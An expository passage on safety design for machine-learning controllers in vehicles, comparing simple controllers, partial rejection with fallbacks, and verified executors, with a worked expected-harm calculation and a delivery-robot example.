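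A simple model may perform worse and still be safer. Suppose a complex speed controller makes a dangerous error in one decision out of 1,000. A check catches 90% of these errors and rejects 1% of all decisions, and each rejection does a thousandth of the harm of a dangerous error. If a dangerous error counts as 1, the expected harm per decision is 0.0001 + 0.01 · 0.001 = 0.00011. A simple controller makes no dangerous errors but slows the car unnecessarily in 5% of decisions. It does less harm overall if each slowdown does less than 0.00011 / 0.05 = 0.0022 times the harm of a dangerous error, which is probably the case on a quiet street near a school.

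*Partial rejection* is the better choice when no simple program can do the task or recognise every danger, but some errors are detectable and the system has an easy fallback. Reading mammograms meets these conditions because radiologists can take the rejected cases. So does reading permanent road signs, since the car can use a map or wait for a clearer image. The required reduction in errors also has to be modest. For a target such as one error in a million, the designer needs an executor or a verifiable model, or has to restrict where the system operates.

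One vehicle can use all three, because the choice depends on the function. A delivery robot might have a verified speed limiter, a lidar executor that brakes for stationary obstacles, and a camera classifier that rejects doubtful sign readings. This division of responsibility is valid only under the conditions it assumes. In dense fog, the lidar executor can no longer protect the robot from obstacles, and the camera cannot replace it, so the robot has to stop somewhere safe before the fog becomes too thick.
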